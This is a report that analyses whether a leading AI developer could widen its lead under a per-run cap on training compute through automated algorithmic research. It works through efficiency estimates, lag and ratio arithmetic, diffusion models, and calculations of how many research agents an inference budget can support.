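# Automated algorithmic research and the leader's advantage under a cap on training compute

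## Training caps, algorithmic progress and the argument for a growing lead

A cap on training compute is a legal limit on the amount of computation a developer may use to train one AI model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model predicts text or carries out tasks well. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so a group of governments that wants to hold AI below some level of capability can try limiting the computation used to train it.

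Capability also depends on how well a developer uses its computation, which a cap does not limit. Two developers with the same permitted budget can train quite different models if one has better methods or data. The difference could grow if AI models take over the search for better methods, because the leading developer would then have the best models for doing that research as well as the best existing methods. It is unclear whether a cap would freeze the leader's advantage or let it grow, because the answer depends on a few quantities that nobody knows well.

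### What a cap would forbid

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, and the compute used to train the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. A cap of, for example, 10^25 FLOP per run would therefore forbid runs as large as those leading companies already do. It would still allow a company to do a hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP each, or to run the finished models continuously.

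That matters because a company uses its chips in three ways. Final training runs produce the models that the company releases or uses. Experiments are mostly smaller or partial training runs that test whether an idea works. Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or do work.

Final training runs take a small share of developers' spending on research and development compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that they made up 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on such compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest went on experiments and other research.

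AI companies use inference internally as well as to run chatbots for customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for auditing how AI companies use their chips, counts three things as internal inference: coding agents that work for the company itself, evaluations of new models, and the practice attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The practice attempts could also be counted as training, so whoever drafts a cap has to decide how to classify them.

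A cap on the size of training runs can leave a company most of its computing capacity for other work. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed. Suppose a company owns 100,000 of them and gets 40% of the rated speed. It would finish the largest permitted run, at 10^25 FLOP, in about three days. Over a year its chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, enough for about 126 such runs. If it trains four full-size models a year, it has about 97% of its capacity left for experiments and inference.

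Other kinds of limit would cover more than training compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes a cap on the total operations an actor may use in a period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, and a cap on the hardware an actor may own and use, such as 5,000 trillion operations a second (five H100s).

| Limit | Final training runs | Experiments | Inference |
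|---|---|---|---|
| Per training run (a training cap) | Restricts the size of each run, not the number | Restricts only experiments larger than the cap | No restriction |
| Total operations per actor and period | All three uses draw on one allowance | Same allowance | Same allowance |
| Hardware per actor | Makes large runs slow | Restricts how many can go on at once | Restricts how many copies of a model can run at once |

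A limit of 10^25 FLOP can be lax or very strict, depending on whether it applies to each training run or to a whole year. A per-run limit would barely constrain the company with 100,000 chips outside its final runs. Under an annual limit, the company could train one full-size model but would then have no operations left to run it. A hardware cap doesn't forbid any particular run, but five H100s at 40% of their rated speed would need about 160 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

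Barnett also asked how much research the stricter limits would have stopped. The study lists 36 improvements to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The developers of two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had adopted all of them. About half could have come from experiments within the compute budget of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or on eight H100 GPUs. These estimates cover only the experiments in the papers that introduced each improvement. They omit failed experiments and later tests at scale, so the actual compute used was higher, but researchers under tighter limits would probably have found ways to use less. A per-run cap of 10^25 FLOP would restrict research far less than either of these limits.

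### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic progress means better methods or data that reach the same capability with less training compute. A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* prefers the name software progress, since much of the gain may have little to do with algorithms. Training efficiency is the running total of that progress: how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, relative to a chosen starting date. The product of training compute and training efficiency is effective compute:

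effective compute = training compute × training efficiency

Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP takes effect, and a developer then triples its training efficiency. Its next model still uses 10^25 FLOP, but is as capable as one that would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods available when the cap began. The developer has built the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent while complying with it.

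The formula treats an improvement as worth the same multiple at every size of training run, but some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports this for the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The formula also counts operations, not dollars or days. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical post on the subject, puts the engineering that keeps chips busy into a separate category, "optimizations". That work makes a run quicker and cheaper without changing the number of operations it uses. Under a cap, it would help a developer do more experiments and more inference, but it would not increase the effective compute of the capped model.

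Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, fits the formula worst. DistilBERT, an early example in the Epoch AI essay, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but it excludes the compute needed to train BERT. A developer that has never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reach its existing level with less compute, but not to go beyond that level. A leader under a cap may therefore be unable to use part of the historical efficiency gain, unless it still has a larger model from before the cap to learn from. A follower doesn't have this limitation if it can access the leader's outputs.

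### How fast efficiency improves

The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, two years of tenfold progress would bring effective compute to 10^27 FLOP. At twofold a year it would reach 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still short of the largest runs on record, and at fiftyfold it would reach 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Depending on the rate, the cap could be a real restraint for years or become ineffective within months.

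Several other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, taken from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests into one scale of capability, estimates about sixfold. In its statistical model, capability rises by 0.168 units whenever training compute multiplies by *e* (about 2.7), and better methods add 0.297 units a year even if training compute stays fixed. A year of better methods is therefore equivalent to about 1.77 such multiplications (0.297/0.168), and *e*^1.77 is about 6. Other versions of the statistical model gave estimates from 1 (no progress) to fiftyfold. Restricting the analysis to AI models at the frontier of algorithmic quality raised the central estimate to ninefold.

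None of these figures is very reliable, as the Epoch AI essay acknowledges. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models reach top scores on most benchmarks before a long trend can appear, so researchers have to estimate trends from few data points. This can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year. The estimates also miss most of the gains from post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning. Developers can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks without improving it as much at other tasks.

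At least one of the best-known statistical models of algorithmic progress also assumes that every lab has equally good methods and data at any given moment. Even a correct estimate for the whole field would therefore not show how far apart the labs are. Parker Whitfill argued that this mistaken assumption could bias the model's estimate far in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

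Still, a gain of several times a year is hard to dismiss. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard test of knowledge. By the essay's calculation, this amounts to a two- to fivefold improvement a year.

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold efficiency gain per year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, but their designs do not seem different enough to account for that. The essay explains the gap partly by scale-dependence and partly by data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter, mix, commission from experts or generate with other models, and they spend billions of dollars on it.

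*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and credits the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself. It tests this estimate on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 seven years later at 1/600 of the cost. The post roughly divides the 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizations and 8 from better data. Only the gains from algorithms and data would count under a cap on operations, and together they come to fortyfold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. These are guesses about a tiny model, but they show how slow progress under a cap could be. A reply to the post, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares families of open models and finds a gain of more than tenfold on one benchmark without distillation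 or synthetic data.

If data accounts for much of the gain, a training cap leaves a lot of room for further progress, because models can use inference compute to write, grade and filter training data.

The newest evidence is OpenAI's figures for the pretraining loss of its models, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

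Both more compute and more efficient use of it lower loss, and the curve alone does not separate the two. In a personal comment reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a staff member of METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis, thinks that efficiency gains make up a very large part of the recent acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) has a more mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years' worth of ordinary human research at once, and also made its runs larger. This fits Don't Worry About the Vase's observation that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the acceleration comes partly from applying a backlog of research, and it would be a mistake to project the 2026 slope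 onto a world with a cap.

### The argument in four premises

Here, the leader is the actor with the highest training efficiency, and a follower is an actor that starts behind it under the same cap. The argument for a growing lead is as follows.

1. The cap leaves inference and experiments largely free.
2. Capped models can do useful research on training efficiency, and more inference buys more of it.
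3. The gains in efficiency continue, or accelerate, without larger training runs.
4. Followers copy the leader's methods more slowly than the leader advances.

Therefore the gap between leader and followers widens, although all of them have the same training budget.

The first three premises concern only the leader. If they hold and followers copy quickly, everyone's capped models improve together, so the cap does less to limit capability but nobody gains a growing lead. If copying is slow but the leader stops improving, even a slow follower eventually catches up. The gap widens only if the leader keeps improving and followers can't keep pace.

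Premise 1 is true of a per-run cap almost by definition. The word "largely" is there because the cap also bans experiments that exceed it, not only final runs. The same issue came up when Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls the result an overhang, a stock of discoveries that companies have made but not yet used. A limit on loss keeps much of that stock out of new models while the limit holds, but under a limit on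 compute a developer may put each discovery straight into its next permitted model.

Premise 2 has some support from current practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of their own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of the company, which tentatively attributes about 80% of a recent doubling in pace to AI assistance. But the models behind that result are frontier models trained without a compute cap. How much a capped model could do depends on how high the cap is.

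Premise 3 is harder to check against the past, because training runs grew for almost the whole period in which anyone has measured efficiency. The Epoch AI essay notes that capabilities improved over the most recent year it covers without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely reason. This is some evidence for the premise, but it covers only one year. The essay still leans towards the view that rapid progress would be hard to sustain without larger runs.

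There is evidence for and against Premise 4. According to another Epoch AI essay, on how smaller labs keep up, companies with more compute have an advantage in efficiency as well as in scale, since testing whether a new method works on large models often takes a lot of compute. A per-run cap would leave that advantage largely in place. But the essay also includes examples of inventions by labs with less compute, such as DeepSeek's methods for more efficient attention and for reinforcement learning, and scarcity gives these labs a reason to try risky ideas that might save compute. The leader's discoveries also may not stay with the leader. Larsen and colleagues warn that they can leak or be stolen, and a theft would give a follower in one day what the leader took months to find.

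## What it means for a lead to widen

Premise 4 compares how fast followers copy with how fast the leader advances. Whether a lead has widened depends partly on how one measures it, and three measures can move in different directions:

- The efficiency ratio is the leader's training efficiency divided by the follower's at the same moment.
- The lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same training efficiency.
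- The capability difference is how much more the leader's capped model can do than the follower's.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on an index of benchmark scores, in a setting without a compute cap. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind in time and 9 points behind in score, and neither gap determines the other.

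### A constant lag behind a faster leader

Suppose the leader's training efficiency multiplies by *g* every year, and the follower reaches each level *L* years later. The follower's efficiency today is whatever the leader's was *L* years ago, so

efficiency ratio = *g*^*L*

A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. A follower nine months behind the leader would need 3^0.75, or about 2.3, times as much compute to get the same result. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the follower could not match a model the leader trained at the cap, because doing so would take about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

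If automated research raises the leader's rate of progress to ninefold a year and the lag stays at nine months, the ratio rises to 9^0.75, or about 5.2. The follower copies as promptly as before, but each month of delay now leaves it further behind. To keep the ratio at 2.3, it would have to halve its lag to four and a half months, because the leader makes two years' worth of the old progress in one.

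The ratio rises to 5.2 over the nine months after the speed-up. During that time, the follower is still working through discoveries from the slower period, so its efficiency grows threefold a year while the leader's grows ninefold. After that, both grow ninefold a year and the ratio stays at 5.2. A single speed-up therefore gives the leader a larger but constant lead. For the ratio to keep rising, either the leader must keep accelerating or the lag must keep lengthening.

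The efficiency ratio depends heavily on the rate of progress. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of that rate from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table gives the ratio for several rates and lags.

| Growth in training efficiency | 4.5-month lag | 9-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
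| 3x a year | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 9x a year | 2.3 | 5.2 | 27 |
| 60x a year | 4.6 | 22 | 465 |

If progress were sixtyfold a year, a follower would have to be only about 2.4 months behind the leader to keep the ratio at 2.3. That may be impossible without a cap. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's methods would have to train a new model, which might take three months. A low cap would shorten training to days for a company with enough chips. The follower's remaining delay would come mostly from finding out what the leader did and making it work.

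By the same arithmetic, a given lag leaves the follower less far behind if progress slows. At 1.7-fold a year, roughly the rate that the sceptical estimate for nanochat implies, a nine-month lag gives a ratio of only 1.5.

All of this assumes that the follower's lag is fixed. A follower might instead close a fixed share of the remaining gap each year, in which case its lag would change with the leader's pace.

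### Three hard cases

**If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute**, multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a statistical model of this form, in which the capability difference between two capped models is 0.168 times the natural logarithm of their efficiency ratio. A ratio of 2.3 gives a difference of 0.14 units, and a ratio of 5.2 gives 0.28. The larger difference equals nearly a year of better methods at the model's historical rate. The speed-up from threefold to ninefold therefore exactly doubles the capability difference, although the lag has not changed.

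Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A follower four months behind would trail by 2 points at the slower rate and by nearly 5 at the faster one. This conversion is rough, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind in early 2026, but Epoch AI measured their average deficit at 8 points. The index also reflects growth in training compute, which a cap would stop.

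**A dangerous capability that appears at a threshold.** Suppose a model can help design a biological weapon once its effective compute passes 10^27 FLOP, and the cap is 10^25. Training efficiency must rise a hundredfold for a model trained at the cap to reach the threshold. The leader gets there in 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year, or 2.1 years if it grows ninefold each year. In both cases, a follower with a nine-month lag gets there nine months later. The time during which only the leader has the capability therefore depends on the lag, not the ratio.

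This puts the two measures in conflict. If the follower halves its lag and so keeps the ratio at 2.3, the lead is unchanged in efficiency, but the time before a second actor has the dangerous capability falls from nine months to four and a half. Governments then have half as long to prepare defences. The lag in a dangerous capability may also differ from the overall lag. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with four months overall.

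As *The Closing Window* argues, governments have to lower the cap once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model under it. If they lower it just fast enough to keep the leader from training one, and the leader's efficiency grows ninefold a year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP has to fall to about 10^24 within a year. The follower has to obey the same lower cap with worse methods. As long as improvements work equally well at every size of run, lowering the cap doesn't change the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's.

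**A ceiling on efficiency.** There may be a limit to how much capability anyone can get out of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the limit is 100 times the efficiency at the starting date, and each year the leader covers half the remaining distance, measured in doublings. The leader's efficiency is then 10 times the starting level after one year, 32 times after two and 56 times after three. If a follower stays exactly nine months behind, the leader is 4.8 times as efficient as the follower after one year, 2.2 times after two, 1.5 times after three and 1.1 times after five, so its efficiency advantage almost disappears even though the lag stays the same.

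Lag can also mislead in the opposite direction, because near a ceiling a long lag may reflect only a small advantage. If the follower never finds the last 5% of improvement, its lag grows by a year every year, while the ratio stays at about 1.05.

### Why equal budgets might close the gap

The contrary view is that gaps between AI developers come mainly from unequal spending, so a cap that equalises training budgets should shrink them. Two models of how capabilities spread are relevant here, although neither is about a cap.

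The earlier one comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which treats an AI model's performance as the result of two conversions. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. Improving either conversion has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the performance that a given budget buys.

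The same efficiency improvement that brings existing capabilities within reach of smaller developers also lets the leader reach new ones, so capabilities can spread without the leader losing its lead. If a large company, a mid-sized company and an individual each keep a constant budget as efficiency improves, the large company reaches a new capability first, then the mid-sized company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company has more advanced capabilities.

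Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to shrink only when performance nears a ceiling or extra performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements gave nobody much of an advantage.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) goes further and argues that the advantage from spending more will fade in general. It compares a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training forever, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and about 14-fold for the leader.

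The argument then depends on a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that predicts loss from compute *C*:

loss = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. Starting from *C*₀ = 10^20 FLOP, the difference in loss after *t* years is

loss difference = 1070 × [(3.9^*t* × *C*₀)^−0.155 − (14^*t* × *C*₀)^−0.155]

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster, so the difference between them first grows and then falls. It peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years, then drops to about 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. The ratio of the two developers' effective compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year throughout.

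The data on real models are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models within a fixed price range had moved closer to the best models on a knowledge test. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to be constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their argument covers models trained with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, which are two of the most likely routes to further progress under a cap, because the scaling law describes learning to predict a fixed body of human text.

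*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same team, narrows the claim. It proves that if two developers' effective compute grows at different exponential rates, the gap between them eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit. On well-behaved measures with no upper limit, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by only 0.7 when compute goes from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP.

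The same skill often has both a bounded and an unbounded measure. An engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours cares about the share of tasks it gets right, which cannot exceed 100%. Another engineer might care about the longest task the AI can finish unaided, which has no obvious limit. If each step of a task fails with a small probability, halving that probability roughly doubles the length of task the AI can finish. So two models might converge on the first measure while diverging on the second. Similarly, any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, but the strongest engines can still improve against each other.

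### What changes under a cap

The two original models share several assumptions, and a cap affects them differently.

| Assumption | Made by | Under a per-run cap |
|---|---|---|
| The leader spends more on each training run | Both | Fails among actors who can afford the largest permitted run |
| Cheaper hardware lets everyone train with more compute | Both | Holds below the cap, fails at the cap |
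| Better methods reach everyone at the same time | Both | Fails if the leader keeps its methods secret |
| Algorithms improve at a steady rate | Gundlach and colleagues | Uncertain |
| Actors have only the models that they train themselves | Pilz and colleagues | Fails if followers can use, distil or steal the leader's model |

The first row gives the best reason to expect equal budgets to close gaps. In both models, the leader's advantage comes from spending more, and setting the leader's and follower's training compute equal in the formula above makes the loss difference zero at every date. The second row also favours small actors, at least for a while, because falling hardware prices bring them closer to the cap while the leader can't go beyond it. But if compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, a $1,000 budget that buys 10^20 FLOP would need about 34 years to reach 10^25.

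Whether the lead widens then depends on whether better methods reach everyone, which a cap does not ensure. Later in their paper, Pilz and colleagues stop assuming that they do. They note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023, and they expect such secrecy to concentrate advances among the leading developers. In a footnote they also anticipate the mechanism in Premise 2, that actors with more compute could run more, and more capable, automated researchers and so improve their efficiency further. Epoch AI likewise expects that this could widen the capability gap between companies even if the gap in their compute stays fixed. A per-run cap does not change these differences in total compute.

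The steady rate of progress is doubtful for another reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its estimated gains, on a log scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If progress slows once runs stop growing, the ratio between the leader and a follower with a constant lag will fall, as in the case of the ceiling.

Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secret methods could slow followers down, but argue that bounded measures still converge in the long run, provided shared progress doesn't stop completely. This is correct, but it may not be much comfort. Suppose a leader and a follower start level under the scaling law above, with a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The leader's efficiency then grows ninefold a year and the follower's threefold. The difference in loss peaks at about 0.036 after four years and then shrinks. By then the leader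 is already 87 times as efficient as the follower, and that ratio continues to triple every year. On a capability scale that is logarithmic in effective compute, the difference grows by the same amount every year indefinitely.

A persistent difference in growth rates is much worse for a follower than a delay of fixed length. If the lag is constant and progress is steady, the efficiency ratio is constant. The capability difference is then constant on a logarithmic scale and vanishes on smooth measures that grow more slowly than the logarithm. If growth rates differ persistently, the difference vanishes only on smooth measures that grow more slowly than the double logarithm, which is a much harder condition to meet.

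Even a tiny difference can matter if the two sides compete directly. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit. Cyberattack and defence may work similarly, since an attacker needs to find only one flaw the defender has missed. In such contests, the leader could win every time even while the follower closes the gap in loss.

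## How a capped model and a large inference budget become research effort

The growth rates in the examples so far were assumptions. How fast a leader could improve under a cap depends on how much research its capped models can do and on whether more inference produces more research (Premise 2).

### The research cycle

Research on training efficiency repeats the same steps. A researcher proposes a change, such as a stricter filter for training text, codes it and trains a small model to see whether it helps. The result guides the next test. A change that keeps doing well gets a larger test, because some improvements shrink or vanish in bigger models. In automated research, agents do all of this. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a long task with tools such as a code editor.

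The training tests use experiment compute, and the other steps use inference compute. The table follows one idea through the cycle, with invented but plausible amounts of work. The agent is a model with 10^11 active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to process each token (a word or part of a word). Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a cap of 10^25 FLOP would let a developer train this model on about 17 trillion tokens.

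| Step | Compute | Amount of work | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Inference | 200,000 tokens | 4 × 10^16 |
| Write and debug the code | Inference | 1 million tokens | 2 × 10^17 |
| Run a small training test | Experiment | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Read the result | Inference | 300,000 tokens | 6 × 10^16 |
| Choose the next test | Inference | 100,000 tokens | 2 × 10^16 |
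| Confirm at larger scale | Experiment | A run at 1% of the cap | 10^23 |

The small test takes about 375 times as many operations as all the inference steps together, and the larger run uses as much compute as 800 small tests. Large experiments also need some inference while they run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers have to spread these experiments over many machines, watch for failures and sometimes step in. There is little data on how well AI can do this work.

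AI has been better at some steps of research than others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that included staff from leading AI companies. It distinguishes the work of research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and collect data, from that of research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering, particularly coding.

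By April 2026 agents could complete a whole research cycle on at least one problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic gave nine parallel agents an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. After 800 hours in total, about 89 each, they had closed 97% of the performance gap the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This was a safety problem with a clear score, and the agents' models were not trained under a cap.

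### From chips to agents

Suppose the company with 100,000 H100s gets 30% of their rated speed (10^15 operations a second each) when it runs the model in the table.

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second

3 × 10^19 / (2 × 10^11) = 1.5 × 10^8 tokens per second

1.5 × 10^8 / 50 = 3 × 10^6 agents

That is three million agents, each handling 50 tokens a second, day and night. In practice the company would have far fewer, for several reasons.

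Memory is one limit on how many agents a chip can run. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which is efficient only if many agents share each fetch. The example needs 30 agents per chip. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for everything each agent has read so far. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model of roughly similar size, these take up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for an agent with 100,000 tokens of code and logs in view. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would have room for only two such agents, even before storing the model itself, and the example's total would fall from three million to 200,000 at most. Newer designs store much less per token, so the loss could be smaller. Still, operations per second are a poor guide to inference capacity, and an index listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also compares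 chips by their memory and the links between them.

Another reason is that chips often run at well below 30% of their rated speed. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15–35% in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At 5%, the company could run 500,000 agents. Some of the work is also wasted, because jobs fail and agents pursue ideas that don't work. Every token an agent reads also counts against the budget, unless the chip still has the results stored from an earlier step.

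Anthropic's demonstration allows a rough check on the figure of three million agents. It used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume, the 100,000 chips cost $200,000 an hour. That pays for only about 9,000 agents at the demonstration's rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the $18,000 may include the agents' experiments and a seller's profit margin, and the model was probably larger than the one in the example. But the two figures differ by a factor of more than 300, which is too large a gap to treat three million as a forecast.

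Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, reach a lower number by a different method. They estimate that the compute needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. The example gives a similar number if the company has only the chips it needs for training. Training the model at the cap in three months takes about 3,200 chips, and at 30% of rated speed those chips could run about 360,000 copies at ten words a second. The company in the example has 31 times as many chips. This would be unusual today, when companies with that many chips train much bigger models, but it would be normal under a per-run cap.

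Eth and Davidson also expected the number of copies to grow to many millions within a few years. One reason is that when training compute rises a hundredfold, the compute needed to run the best model rises only about tenfold, so the cluster used for training can run ten times as many copies. A cap removes this source of growth. The leader could still get more agents by buying more chips or by reducing the compute its models need to run. Eth and Davidson estimate that the number of operations needed to run a model halves roughly every six months.

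An agent is also not necessarily equivalent to one researcher. The first systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thinking. In that case, according to Eth and Davidson, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. At that rate, the three million agents in the example would do the work of about a thousand.

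### Diminishing returns to more agents

Ten times as many agents will usually do less than ten times as much research. Some of them try the same ideas. Others have to wait, because the right next test depends on the result of the last one. A simple way to represent this is

research effort = (inference budget)^0.5

With this formula, 10 times the inference gives 3.2 times the effort, and 100 times the inference gives 10 times the effort. The exponent of 0.5 is an illustration, and the true value for AI agents could well be higher or lower. If agents share results well, as in Anthropic's common forum, they should duplicate less work.

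The penalty favours followers with small budgets. In the periods that Denain and Wu studied, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research and development compute as MiniMax, which spent $141 million. If an exponent of 0.5 applied to all of that spending, OpenAI would have had about six times MiniMax's research effort, which is a much smaller lead but still a large one.

The penalty also makes the speed of agents more valuable than their number. Suppose a company halves the number of agents and runs each twice as fast. Doubling the speed doubles each agent's output, while halving the number divides total effort by only 1.4, so effort rises by about 40%. Epoch AI notes that people used to consider a model fast enough if it kept up with human reading speed, but that this standard is obsolete now that models work in long agent loops. Faster service wastes more of each chip's capacity, though,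 because each chip must serve fewer agents.

Even perfectly coordinated agents need experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here can be human or AI, and experiment compute is used to test ideas. Ten times the labour with the same experiment compute gives 3.5 times the progress. If the parallel penalty also applies, ten times the inference gives only 3.2 times the labour, and therefore 1.9 times the progress.

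In the research cycle above, agents could quickly run out of chips to test their ideas. If each idea gets one small test, about 350 of the 100,000 chips could run roughly 10,000 agents, enough to keep all the other chips busy with tests. The company would then complete some 29,000 tests a day. If it moved half its chips from experiments to agents, it would have 150 times as many ideas but half as many tests.

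The share of chips that agents can usefully take depends heavily on the size of the tests. If a test with a hundredth of the compute is good enough, that share is about a quarter. But the tests needed may be getting larger. Among the 36 pretraining improvements that Barnett studied, the compute required for the more expensive ones doubled each year.

Some useful work needs much less testing. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading AI company said that internal AI tools had helped him generate about a thousand new environments, the practice tasks that models learn from in reinforcement learning. Companies also use models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. A developer still has to check that the resulting data improve a model, but one training test can cover millions of examples. Work on data could therefore be the easiest way for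 a leader to turn a large inference budget into efficiency.

### Thinking longer and trying again

A developer can also use inference compute to improve each agent's performance instead of running more agents. Recent reasoning models do significantly better when they can reason for longer. A capped model can therefore match a somewhat stronger model on some tasks by using more compute per task.

Repeated attempts work in a similar way. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a difficult coding problem on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

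1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

For this problem, a large budget that pays for 50 agents running a weak model gets about the same result as one agent running a model that succeeds 92% of the time on its first try.

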